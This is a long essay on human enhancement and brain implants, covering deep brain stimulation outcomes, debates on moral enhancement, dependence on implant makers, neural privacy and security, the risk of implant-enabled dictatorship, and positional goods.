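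This is a good answer to whether a person could reasonably choose radical enhancement for themselves, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. A new parent who loses interest in old friends may hurt them, but a much more capable person who stops caring about others could endanger them. Small steps would give society time to notice problems, but they also make gradual changes in values easier to miss. The pauses would help only if people compared the enhanced person with who they were at the start, as well as at the last pause.

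### What deep brain stimulation has done to patients

Some evidence about devices that change people comes from deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) explains that this structure helps people hold back an action while they think. In the standard model of a decision, the brain gathers evidence for each option and acts when the evidence for one reaches a threshold. The subthalamic nucleus helps raise that threshold when the choice is hard, which makes people slower and more accurate.

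Brain stimulation can interfere with people's tendency to wait for more evidence before making a hard decision. In one experiment, patients judged which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting while their stimulator switched on and off in bursts. They normally waited for more evidence on harder trials, but not when a burst arrived 0.4 to 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared. A device can therefore make someone decide more hastily without giving them any new desires.

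Impulse control disorders, such as pathological gambling and compulsive shopping, usually improve after Parkinson's patients have surgery to implant a brain stimulator. Up to about 25% of patients on medication have one of these disorders, mainly because of drugs that act on the dopamine system. Herz and colleagues think the disorders improve because the stimulator allows doctors to reduce the drugs. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, cites a study that followed 217 patients. Of the 23 who had a disorder before surgery, 22 were free of it a year later, while eight patients developed a new one.

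Milder changes in behaviour seem more evenly split between improvement and decline. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* followed 55 patients for six months with a questionnaire. Impulsive and compulsive behaviour worsened in 27.3% and improved in 29.1%. Clinics may also miss cases. In a survey cited in *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*, 67% of centres had seen new disorders after surgery, but only 13% used formal assessment tools consistently.

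Researchers also disagree about whether stimulation changes patients' personalities. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked patients before surgery to name the three characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners rated those characteristics then, and again six and twelve months after surgery. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 showed clearly more of at least one valued characteristic at six months, and only four showed clearly less of one. The care partners' ratings were similar. This is good evidence that patients seldom lose what they most want to keep. However, the study had no comparison group, and rating characteristics chosen in advance could miss an unwelcome new one, such as recklessness.

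*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) found much more change. The researchers asked 17 patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, how the patient had changed since treatment began, typically about four years earlier. Twelve patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives said the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less so. But people's memories of what someone was like years ago are unreliable, and Parkinson's gets worse over time. The scoring also exaggerated how common change was, since a single altered answer could count as a change in a trait.

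Studies that compare patients with and without stimulators cannot easily separate the effects of the device from those of the disease. In Arten and Hamdan (2025), *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, 23 patients with stimulators scored lower on extraversion than 23 on drugs alone, but they had also been ill for about twice as long. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other four traits. Randomised trials would be the best way to settle the matter, but a review by Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, notes a lack of them.

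*Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months afterwards. The interviewees noticed changes in personality, but some felt that the treatment had brought back the person who existed before the illness.

Large, harmful changes therefore seem to be uncommon, though smaller ones may be fairly frequent. None of the studies found that stimulation turned patients against other people, but they offer only limited reassurance about enhancement, because the stimulators treat a movement disorder and don't take over any of the patient's reasoning. The fall in impulse control disorders probably wouldn't carry over to healthy people, since they take no dopamine drugs that doctors could reduce. The hastiness might carry over if an enhancement stimulated the same circuits. Patients and relatives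 disagreed about agreeableness, so relying on enhanced people's own reports of whether they have changed would be risky.

### Caring about people who seem slow

An enhanced person could keep the same values but apply them to fewer people. Someone who thought many times faster than their friends might find conversation with them tedious, and spend more and more time with other enhanced people. Blackford uses the word "posthumans" for people enhanced so far that they are no longer human. He thinks it would be a serious problem if humans and posthumans stopped feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, and that cooperation could break down and lead to hostility and civil strife. Unenhanced people might also come to fear or hate the enhanced.

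People readily divide others into groups. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris discusses research which found that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet, as a by-product of mental machinery that evolved to detect alliances. If race can trigger that machinery, a visible difference in speed of thought probably could too. Harris argues that the tendency cannot be very powerful, because everyone has it while virulent racism probably affects only a minority of people. He adds that education, public disapproval and laws have dramatically reduced racism over the past century. That is encouraging, but those reforms worked among people who had similar abilities once they had similar opportunities, whereas a radically enhanced person would be right to believe that other people were slower.

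People can care about those who think more slowly than they do. Parents love their toddlers, and many people devote their lives to looking after relatives with dementia. But they often make decisions for the people they look after. An enhanced person who was fond of ordinary humans might still see no reason to let them vote on anything important.

Power could also change how enhanced people behaved. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt, and many rulers have become crueller in office. It is hard to tell how much power changed them, because ruthless people are more likely to seek it and may have used it to do what they always wanted. An enhanced person might behave worse even if their character stayed the same. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that pilots, doctors and chefs are in a position to kill hundreds of people,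 and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. Someone clever enough to evade those safeguards would have only their conscience to restrain them.

### How a few bad actors could be enough

Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer would be dangerous even if it changed nobody's values, because some people already want to do terrible things. Their argument, which Harris quotes in full, starts from the claim that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people with nuclear or biological weapons. In a huge population, a few people will be immoral enough to use them. Only a very large moral enhancement of humanity could ensure that nobody did, and that is unlikely to be possible soon. Persson and Savulescu conclude that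 faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse until effective moral enhancement exists. They also think such enhancement should be compulsory if anyone develops a safe form of it.

A simple calculation shows why they worry about such small numbers of people. Let *n* people have the ability to cause a catastrophe, and let each misuse it at some point in their life with probability *p*. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p. If their choices are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore

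1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People with the ability | Chance of at least one misuse if p is 1 in a million | Chance if p is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 63% |

Making everyone ten times less likely to misuse the ability only offsets a tenfold increase in the number of people who have it. Keeping the risk of any misuse to 1% among 10 million people would require each person's chance of misusing it, *p*, to be about one in a billion, and no school, religion or drug has ever made people that reliable.

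A small enhanced elite would be safer by this calculation only if its members were trustworthy. If 100 people each had a one in 1,000 chance of misusing their abilities, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be 9.5%, the same as for 100,000 people who each had a one in a million chance. The formula also works only if people go wrong independently, which they might not if they all used the same implant.

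Enhancement matters in this argument only if it lets more people cause a catastrophe or lets each of them do more damage. Persson and Savulescu themselves list AI among the technologies that could give millions of people such power this century. If an ordinary person with an AI system could already design a dangerous virus, enhancing that person's brain would add little to the risk.

### Harris's reply

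Harris rejects the starting claim that harm is easier than benefit. In 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa tackled a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved everyone on board within minutes. Vaccines have saved millions of people. Persson and Savulescu answer that people rarely get an opportunity like Schuringa's, while most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day they chose. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, but spreading the virus through major airports would be much quicker. They are right that harm is easier, for the reason they give. A human life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it.

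Harris's stronger objection is that cleverer people would also be better at defence. Enhanced scientists might develop a vaccine before an engineered disease spread far. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the risk from 10 million people with a *p* of one in a million would fall from near certainty to 9.5%. Whether defenders could do that well depends on the weapon.

He also points out that people can cause a catastrophe without malice. The astronomer Martin Rees warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that one could be too many. Making such a person kinder would not make them more careful, while cognitive enhancement might. This probably holds for familiar tasks, but ability without wisdom can also lead people to attempt things they would once have left alone. A better biologist makes fewer mistakes in each experiment, yet may take on experiments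 in which a single mistake could kill millions. Persson and Savulescu accept that carelessness is also a danger, and say that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient.

Harris adds that delay also does harm, because people die every day of diseases that faster science might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back the research needed for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu say they never proposed stopping cognitive enhancement and want cognitively enhanced science to help find ways of improving people's morals. That removes much of the practical disagreement, but it also means going ahead with cognitive enhancement, the dangerous kind, before moral enhancement exists as a safeguard.

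The two sides still disagree about whether biomedical treatment can make people morally better. In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Douglas proposes improving people's motives by weakening emotions such as the impulse towards violent aggression. Harris doubts that any treatment could weaken only the harmful emotions, since a strong aversion to someone who tortures the people one loves is part of a sound morality. He expects education and clearer thinking to work better. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that the two kinds of enhancement are hard to separate, because improving someone's thinking partly means aiming at certain moral goods. Persson and Savulescu conceded in 2008 that biomedical treatment of people's moral dispositions was possible "only to a very small extent".

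Harris's deepest objection is about freedom. He thinks there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid doing, and says he would not want to give up freedom even for survival. Persson and Savulescu reply that morally enhanced people would act well for the same reasons that good people do now, and nobody thinks good people are unfree. But they have also defended the God Machine, a hypothetical computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to commit an atrocity. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the loss of the rest. Such a machine could stop catastrophes without making anyone a better person, but everyone would have to trust whoever controlled it.

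## Who controls a mind that depends on a device?

A brain implant poses a smaller version of the God Machine's problem, because its user has to trust whoever controls it. The user relies on a company for software, repairs and often the AI system the implant connects to. An attacker who broke into the company's systems, or a government that gave it orders, could use the company's access to the implant. Someone with an implant might be cleverer than everyone around them and still have less power than the people who run the device.

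### When the maker stops supporting an implant

Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people crude vision by stimulating the retina. More than 350 people received one, according to Fierce Biotech. The company began phasing it out in 2019, nearly collapsed, and then planned a merger with a firm that made drug-delivery implants. Users could no longer get upgrades or repairs. Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* quotes the IEEE Spectrum investigation that revealed this. One user, Barbara Campbell, was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station at rush hour when her implant beeped and shut down.

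Second Sight had promised another user, Ross Doerr, lifetime support. He said in a recording played on Science Friday that this turned out to mean "the life of the company making the promise". Jeroen Perk's system broke in November 2020, leaving him with no artificial vision and no support, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*. Second Sight had stopped making the Argus II to concentrate on a brain implant. *Neurotech Notables #59* (2026) reported that another company, Science Corp, won clearance in July 2026 to sell the newer PRIMA retinal chip in the European Union. Buyers of the chip will also depend on one company for repairs.

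People can depend on an implant that only reads brain activity. In 2010 Rita Leggett, who had severe epilepsy, joined a 15-patient Australian trial of a device from the company NeuroVista, according to the Star-Telegram. The implant read her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and the device had to be removed. Leggett agreed to the operation, and the people running the trial let her keep the implant for as long as they could. But if the battery had failed or the wound had become infected, the company could not have helped.

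*How I became myself after merging with a computer* draws on interviews with her over six years. She reported feeling more capable with the implant and suffering lasting trauma after losing it. The paper argues that removing the device took away abilities it had given her and may have infringed her rights. This is a single case, and a seizure warning matters more to someone with epilepsy than most enhancements would to a healthy person. Even so, somebody who had built a career on an enhanced memory would lose a great deal if the implant stopped working. They would also be in a weak position if the maker raised its prices, because switching to a different implant would take brain surgery.

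A device that writes to the brain would let its maker do more than withdraw the product. Well-timed stimulation made the Parkinson's patients described earlier decide more hastily. A company with such access might be able to hurry a customer into renewing a subscription, and the customer would probably not know. This is speculation, since the patients were not deciding whether to buy anything.

### Who holds the recordings, and who owns the AI?

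Implants also give their makers recordings of brain activity. Sankaran and Chiong (2026) observe in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* that speech implants need enormous investment although few people have severe speech disorders. Sceptics therefore suspect that companies really want the data, which could help them target advertising and predict behaviour. Companies do have a commercial incentive to use the data this way, but that isn't evidence that any of them does.

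A company could learn a lot about users from brain recordings without decoding their thoughts. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) distinguishes decoding what somebody is thinking or feeling now from using statistics to infer their traits and risks. Recordings from a speech implant might show its maker how fast a disease was advancing, whether a drug was working, or that the user's mind was starting to decline, perhaps before the user knew. An insurer or employer could use such a profile to set prices or turn people away.

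Old brain recordings can also become more revealing. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified more than fifty classes of mental process from brain scans archived for unrelated purposes. Users who let a company keep their recordings for 20 years are therefore agreeing to inferences that nobody can yet describe.

A device maker gains more influence if it also supplies the AI. In October 2026 Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a trial participant who cannot speak, building new features and testing them with him. He can now think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on the AI model Grok carries it out on his computer, according to Tesla Mag. This is a prototype with one known user, and Neuralink gave no figures for its accuracy. Musk is chief executive of both Neuralink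 and SpaceX, which merged this year with xAI, the maker of Grok (ABC News, *From rockets to brain implants*, 2026). One person therefore controls both the company that decodes the request and the company whose AI determines how to carry it out.

Another Neuralink patient, Bradford Smith, has used Grok to draft some of his replies on X, a social network that also belongs to SpaceX. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* asks whether Smith or Musk's software is speaking in such posts. Smith can reject any draft, but writing his own takes longer. If he accepts drafts that are close enough to what he meant, whoever trains Grok has some influence over what he says, even if the implant writes nothing to his brain. Musk hopes that AI layers will spread power, but they would concentrate it if one company could change everyone's layer with an update.

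### Can an implant pick up private thoughts?

Many people think partly in inner speech, the silent talk they use to rehearse a phone number or plan what to say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examined it in four people who had lost most or all of their intelligible speech. They had electrodes in the motor cortex to decode their attempts to talk. Imagining a word produced much the same pattern of activity as trying to say it, but weaker.

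Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the system got 26% wrong for one and 54% for the other. The researchers had told the participants what to imagine and had trained the decoder on up to an hour of each person's inner speech and on earlier recordings of attempted speech.

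The researchers also tested whether the electrodes would pick up inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant saw three arrows, remembered them, and then moved a joystick in the same directions. The decoder could distinguish between different sequences using activity in a speech area, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". It could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised a drawing of lines. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers in the decoded output tended to rise as they counted.

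Ordinary thinking was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked participants to think about a favourite film quote, for instance, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Such an implant can sometimes decode words a person recites silently, but it can't follow a train of thought, and some thinking may not involve words at all.

Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. Overall activity in the motor cortex differs between trying to speak and only imagining it, so they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. In tests on recorded data, this blocked inner speech without making attempted speech harder to decode. The second safeguard, for people who want to communicate by inner speech, keeps the system locked until the user thinks of a keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, the system detected whether she had thought of the keyword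 with 98.75% accuracy.

Both safeguards protect users from broadcasting a private thought by accident, but not from whoever runs the device, because both are software that this party could change. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech picked up inner speech better than chance. A keyword lock also has to monitor the brain all the time to notice the keyword, as a smart speaker does with sound. Neuralink's October work weakened one of these controls. Its participant used to start and stop recording his speech with a button, but software now detects when he is trying to talk. This is a great convenience for someone who cannot move, but it replaces a control he operated himself.

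The risk to privacy also depends on where in the brain the electrodes are. Sankaran and Chiong explain that the motor cortex is most active when a person deliberately tries to speak, while the network that represents meaning is also active when someone watches a film, listens or thinks. A decoder for that network recovers the gist of a thought rather than exact words, and might do so whether or not the person wanted to communicate. Such decoders are less accurate than motor decoders and at a much earlier stage of development. But patients with damage to the motor areas for speech may need one, so researchers have a good medical reason to develop the more intrusive technology.

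### What an attacker could do

Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, cite a survey of seven implant designs, none of which encrypted its data. The survey dates from 2020 and includes an early Neuralink design, so it does not show how secure today's products are. Implants must run on very little power, partly because heat damages brain tissue, and encryption uses some of that power. But the engineers who did the survey built encryption into their own design without exceeding the power limit, so the omission was avoidable.

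Schroder and colleagues also found that older medical devices treat anyone who connects to them as authorized. Newer implants can receive software updates, which they need because people will keep finding flaws during the 12 to 15 years an implant may stay in the head. But attackers could also use the update system to reach the implant. Users have to either trust whoever sends the updates or refuse them and keep the old flaws.

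An attacker could steal recordings from an implant that only reads brain activity, or alter its output. If someone speaks through the device, it might leave out a word or add one, and they would have trouble proving that an added word was not theirs. An attacker could also disable the implant, and the user might then need surgery. If the implant can stimulate the brain, an attacker might be able to use it to cause unwanted movements or change what a blind user sees.

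Extortion may be the most likely motive for attacking a brain implant. Bagley and colleagues report that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, rose by nearly 50% in 2025. They warn that brain implants could become a prominent target. A person whose voice or job depended on an implant would be under pressure to pay quickly.

Schroder and colleagues describe attacks on implants that were all demonstrations by researchers, such as one on an insulin pump in 2011. Schroder and colleagues expect an average patient to face mostly opportunists with little skill, and prominent people to face more capable attackers. That matters for enhancement because ministers, generals and AI researchers would be among the people with the most reason to want it. A rival state might get more from one general's implant than from years of ordinary spying. A flaw in a popular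 implant could also affect millions of users at once. Bagley and colleagues conclude that security research lags well behind the devices.

### Rafferty's argument about permanent dictatorship

Jack Rafferty argues that BCIs could help a totalitarian government stay in power forever. Such governments usually fall because citizens rebel, insiders turn against the ruler, or a foreign army invades. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion, and BCIs could help prevent the other two. Secret police can follow what people do, but they struggle to identify a party official who secretly despises the regime. An implant that read attitudes could expose that official. One that altered brain activity could punish disloyal thoughts with pain or fear, or reduce the anger behind them.

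The economist Bryan Caplan suggested that a totalitarian state could last only if it ruled the world, because its citizens would otherwise envy people in freer countries. Rafferty replies that a government able to control its citizens' envy would not need to worry about this. Democracies would still sometimes collapse, but the dictatorships that replaced them would never fall.

Implants that made dictatorships harder to escape could greatly reduce the share of free countries, even if they worked imperfectly. Suppose that in each decade a free country has a 2% chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 20% chance of becoming free. In the long run, 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%, of countries would be free. If implants cut a dictatorship's chance of becoming free to 2%, that share would fall to 50%. If they cut it to zero, half of the free countries would become dictatorships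 within about 340 years, and eventually all of them would.

Rafferty multiplies five probabilities to estimate the risk over the next 100 years:

| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced BCIs become widespread | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their people | 30% | 70% |
| Totalitarian rule spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
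| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

For comparison, Caplan's estimate for global totalitarianism works out at about 0.5% per century. Rafferty calls the lower figures conservative, but they depend heavily on judgement. If the chance in the second row were 3%, the lower total would be under 0.1%. In the last row before the total, Rafferty also assumes most of what the argument is supposed to establish, that a regime with implants would not fall.

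### Could a regime detect dissent, or prevent it?

Current brain decoders could not identify a dissident who stays silent. They need training data from each user, and an unwilling subject could spoil it by thinking of something else. Even with cooperative volunteers, they turn free thought into gibberish. A regime might instead look for an emotional reaction to the leader's picture, which is a much simpler signal but would produce many false alarms. Suppose one citizen in 100 is a serious dissident, and a test correctly classifies 95% of dissidents and 95% of loyal citizens. Among a million people, it would flag 9,500 dissidents and 49,500 loyal citizens. A brutal government could punish all 59,000, but people would soon learn that being loyal did not keep them safe. The regime might benefit more from fear of the test than from its accuracy, since people who believed a machine could read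 their minds might try not to have forbidden thoughts.

The government would also have to get the devices into people's heads, and a state that could force brain surgery on a whole population would already have extraordinary control over it. Rafferty expects people to adopt BCIs willingly, for health or work, and governments to take over the devices later. That is more plausible, but Rafferty counts a government as successful once it controls roughly 20% of its people this way, and the other 80% could still rebel.

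A ruler might do better to implant only the people who could carry out a coup, such as generals, bodyguards and senior officials, and make surgery a condition of promotion. That would take thousands of operations instead of millions. It would remove some threats to the regime, but the technicians who ran the system could watch or disable the whole leadership, so the ruler would have to fear them instead. A foreign government that found a flaw in the implants could do the same.

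Preventing dissent would be harder than detecting it. Today's stimulators can change mood, movement or how hastily a person acts, but they are too crude to remove an opinion about a government. Causing pain does not require such precision, so a regime could watch people with ordinary cameras and use an implant only to punish what they did. That would be possible long before mind reading, though dictators have always had other ways to hurt people.

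AI surveillance already does much of what Rafferty expects implants to do. An AI system can read every message a population sends and track faces across cameras, all without surgery. Most dissent becomes dangerous to a government only when people find one another and make plans, which usually requires communicating. Implants would help a government most against a careful insider who tells nobody about a coup until the day it happens. So they might make a dictatorship last somewhat longer, but most of the added danger in the next few decades probably comes from AI. Caplan's figure dates from 2008, before any of these AI systems existed, so it may be far too low an estimate of the risk without implants.

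Democracies as well as dictatorships have shown an interest in controlling people through their brains. Sankaran and Chiong report that in the 1970s the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Nixon administration's Department of Justice funded research on using brain surgery and electrical stimulation to control urban unrest. The researchers attributed urban violence to faults in Black people's brains rather than to racism. The Black magazine Ebony investigated the research, civil rights organisations from the NAACP to the Black Panther Party opposed it, and the Congressional Black Caucus led the opposition in Washington. Several states then passed laws regulating psychosurgery. The opponents could organise because the press was free and the technology had not yet been implanted in their brains.

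## How does enhancement for survival differ from enhancement for status?

People might agree to depend on a company for part of their mind if the device kept them alive. They would have much less reason to agree if it only put them ahead of their neighbours, because they would lose that lead once their neighbours had the device too. Advocates of merging with AI say they are offering survival, so it matters whether an implant would provide that or only status.

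### What remains when everyone has it

In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom (2003) compares height with health. Taller men in Western societies earn more and have more social influence, so parents have a reason to want an extra inch or two for a son. But if everybody grew two inches, nobody would be better off. Someone who becomes healthier is better off whether or not other people do too, and is less likely to infect them.

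One way to distinguish enhancement for survival from enhancement for status is to compare a world where everyone has the enhancement with one where nobody does. It serves survival if people are better protected against death or disaster when everyone has it, as with resistance to disease. It serves status if its value vanishes when everyone has it, as with extra height.

The test should compare a world where nearly everyone has an enhancement with one where nobody does, rather than measure how much one more person would gain. When nearly everyone in a town has had a measles vaccine, one more dose does little for the person who gets it, because they were unlikely to catch measles anyway. Vaccines resemble height in that each person benefits less as others get the same thing, but the whole town is far safer than it would be if nobody were vaccinated. A quicker test is to ask how someone with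 the enhancement should feel when a neighbour gets it too. A vaccinated person should be pleased, while a tall person who values height as an advantage should be sorry.

Some enhancements serve neither survival nor status. An implant that made music sound more beautiful would provide an absolute benefit, meaning one that a person keeps even if everyone else gets it too, but it would not protect anybody. An enhancement for survival must provide an absolute benefit that protects people.

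### Standing on tiptoe

Height is a positional good, one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* in 1976. Roache (2008), in *Enhancement and Cheating*, quotes his line that "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". One person on tiptoe gets a better view, partly by blocking someone else's, but when the whole crowd does it, people see no more than before and are less comfortable.

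Economists and philosophers have since used Hirsch's term in several ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch himself meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as leadership jobs, paintings by old masters and land by the sea. Height is not scarce in that sense, since doctors could in principle make every child taller. But they cannot increase the number of leadership jobs, so a taller child who gets one takes it from somebody else.

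Tyssedal also points out that people will compete for such goods even if they don't care about status. Someone may want a house by the sea only because they like to swim. Parents may want their child to be taller only to help the child get a secure job. "Status" in the test is therefore shorthand for any advantage over other people.

Many enhancements provide both kinds of benefit. Even health has some competitive value, as the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift have observed, because healthy people are better placed to win jobs. A simple formula separates the two parts:

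value to the owner = A + R × (1 − s)

Here A is the absolute benefit, R is the advantage over rivals when none of them has the enhancement, and s is the share of rivals who have it. A memory implant might be worth 10 to its owner for the pleasure and convenience of remembering more, and another 30 for beating rivals to jobs. It would then be worth 40 to the first user, 25 once half the rivals have one, and 10 once they all do. If the expense and risks of surgery are equivalent to a loss of 20, the first user gains 20 overall, but each person loses 10 overall once everyone has the implant. The formula leaves out benefits to other people, which can be large. An implant that helped its owner cure a disease would be worth far more to society than to the owner.

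### Are people unfit for the modern world?

Some philosophers use a mismatch argument to claim that people need enhancement to cope with modern life, whatever happens with AI. Humans and their ancestors spent about 99.5% of the past two million years in small bands of hunter-gatherers, and natural selection favoured traits that helped them reproduce in those conditions. Even the best possible brain for a small band is unlikely to be the best one for a city of strangers. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu note that the savannah had no police, planes or hijackers. They conclude that people have strong reasons to improve on what evolution left them if they can, including by biomedical means.

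If the argument is right, enhancement could provide an absolute benefit, because everyone could become better suited to modern life at the same time. The philosopher Hugh Desmond replies in *In Service to Others* that the argument treats people as isolated individuals, each with a brain that does or doesn't fit its surroundings. Human toddlers are about as good as young chimpanzees at problems involving space or cause and effect, but far better at learning from others. Much of human adaptation happens through this kind of learning, as communities develop new skills and rules and pass them on. People can therefore adapt to new conditions without changing their biology.

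Desmond (2023), in *Future Human Success*, adds that some supposed novelties are not very new. Hunter-gatherers had no police officers, but they enforced social rules. Planes are a better example of something new, but people can get used to new machines, as rail passengers did without enhancement. In the 1860s and 1870s, English newspapers reported that rail travel was driving healthy passengers insane, and doctors warned that the human body was not made for such speed.

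Desmond's main reply is that many wishes to enhance are really wishes for status. Nobody is trying to develop a drug that makes people blink unusually fast, because fast blinking wins no respect or money. Parents do seek treatment for healthy short children, because they fear that others will bully the children or refuse to promote them. These children may seem badly suited to the modern world, but only because it rewards height for little reason. Desmond concludes that people should change what society rewards rather than change the children.

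This answer is convincing for height, because treating every short child would still leave some children shorter than the rest. But it offers little help to parents whose child will grow up long before attitudes change. It also fails for dangers unrelated to rank. A fairer society would still need protection from a new virus, and it would not remove Persson and Savulescu's worry that a few people could kill millions.

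### Dominance, prestige and service

Desmond expects people to keep caring about status. A review of the psychological research found the desire for it across cultures, genders, ages and personalities. Desmond's aim is to direct that desire towards something useful, which is possible because people can gain status in two ways. Dominance is rank held through the threat of force, as in a pecking order among hens. Prestige is respect freely given to someone who is good at something. A surgeon who gains prestige by operating better has also helped patients, so competition for prestige can leave the whole community better off.

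Prestige can turn into dominance, because a person with many admirers can use them to suppress a rival. Human societies guard against this by expecting high-status people to provide something in return, such as expertise or a willingness to take risks, and by punishing those who don't. Desmond bases what he calls the service view on this expectation, arguing that people should judge an enhancement by whether it would help them serve others without dominating them. On this view, a surgeon or pilot might be justified in taking a stimulant to stay alert, even if it slightly harmed them.

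Unlike the survival/status test, the service view takes motive into account. A surgeon might take the stimulant purely to become famous and still save lives. Under the test, those lives are an absolute benefit whatever the motive, but Desmond also cares about the motive because it affects what the surgeon does with the resulting power. In this respect he would treat enhanced people like members of a profession. Society accepts that some doctors are much more skilled than others, as long as it can expect them to use their skill for patients.

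Somebody has to decide what counts as service, a problem Desmond raises against drugs or devices meant to make people more public-spirited. A committee chair who silences a speaker may be protecting the group from hate speech or suppressing a challenger, and the device's designer would have to know the difference. The service view has the same problem, because someone with greatly superior abilities might sincerely believe that ruling other people was the best way to serve them. Doctors have colleagues who can recognise bad treatment, and patients who can go elsewhere. But if only other enhanced people could follow an enhanced person's reasoning, everyone else would have to take the claim of service on trust.

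### What people say they want

The best-documented case is growth hormone for children who are short but healthy. The US FDA has allowed it since 2003 for roughly the shortest 1% of children, but the European regulator has not. *GH Therapy in Non–Growth Hormone-Deficient Children* (Guzzetti, Ibba and colleagues, 2024) reports an average gain of about 3 to 4 centimetres in adult height, although responses vary widely and the trials are weak. If every child gained 4 centimetres, the same children would still be the shortest 1%.

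*Motives for choosing growth-enhancing hormone treatment in adolescents with idiopathic short stature* (Visser – van Balen, Geenen and colleagues, 2005) studied 38 short Dutch children aged 11 to 13 who had joined a trial in which half would receive daily growth hormone injections for three years, along with a drug to delay puberty. Before treatment began, 44.5% of the parents expected their child to have worse job prospects than people of normal height, and 39% expected their child to have more difficulty finding a spouse. The worry about marriage was much more common among parents of boys (77%) than parents of girls (17%). The children reported normal self-esteem and mood, and felt more accepted by their peers than average. The researchers inferred motives from the parents' worries, so the figures do not show how many parents chose treatment because of them. But they suggest that the parents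 were thinking more about how their children would later compete with others than about any present suffering.

Other parents have mixed concerns. *Health-Related Quality of Life, Stress, Caregiving Burden and Special Needs of Parents* summarises a US survey of 166 parents who were considering growth hormone for a child. Some of the children had a hormone deficiency. Of the parents, 60% were concerned about how their child compared with others, and 54% were concerned about health in general.

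Doctors often go along with such wishes. Grimberg, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in the management of healthy short youth following GH stimulation testing*, followed 115 healthy short children for about two years after hormone tests at a Philadelphia hospital. Growth hormone reached a normal level in 61 of them, but doctors still offered the treatment to 22 of those children, and 17 started it. The tests are unreliable, so doctors had some reason to look beyond the results. But Grimberg and colleagues cite evidence that parents' concern makes a prescription more likely regardless of how the child is growing. They say prejudice against short people is one reason the use of growth hormone in American children nearly tripled between 2001 and 2016.

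Athletes who take banned drugs want a competitive advantage, but for different reasons. *Attitudes towards Doping and Related Experience in Spanish National Cycling Teams* cites a study of 978 German elite athletes, in which the most common reasons for drug use were athletic success (86%) and money (74%). In research that Desmond relies on, athletes also mentioned respect, popularity and becoming a hero. *Context matters* lists other incentives from the same research, including pressure from others and recovery from injury, which benefits an athlete even if all the others recover too.

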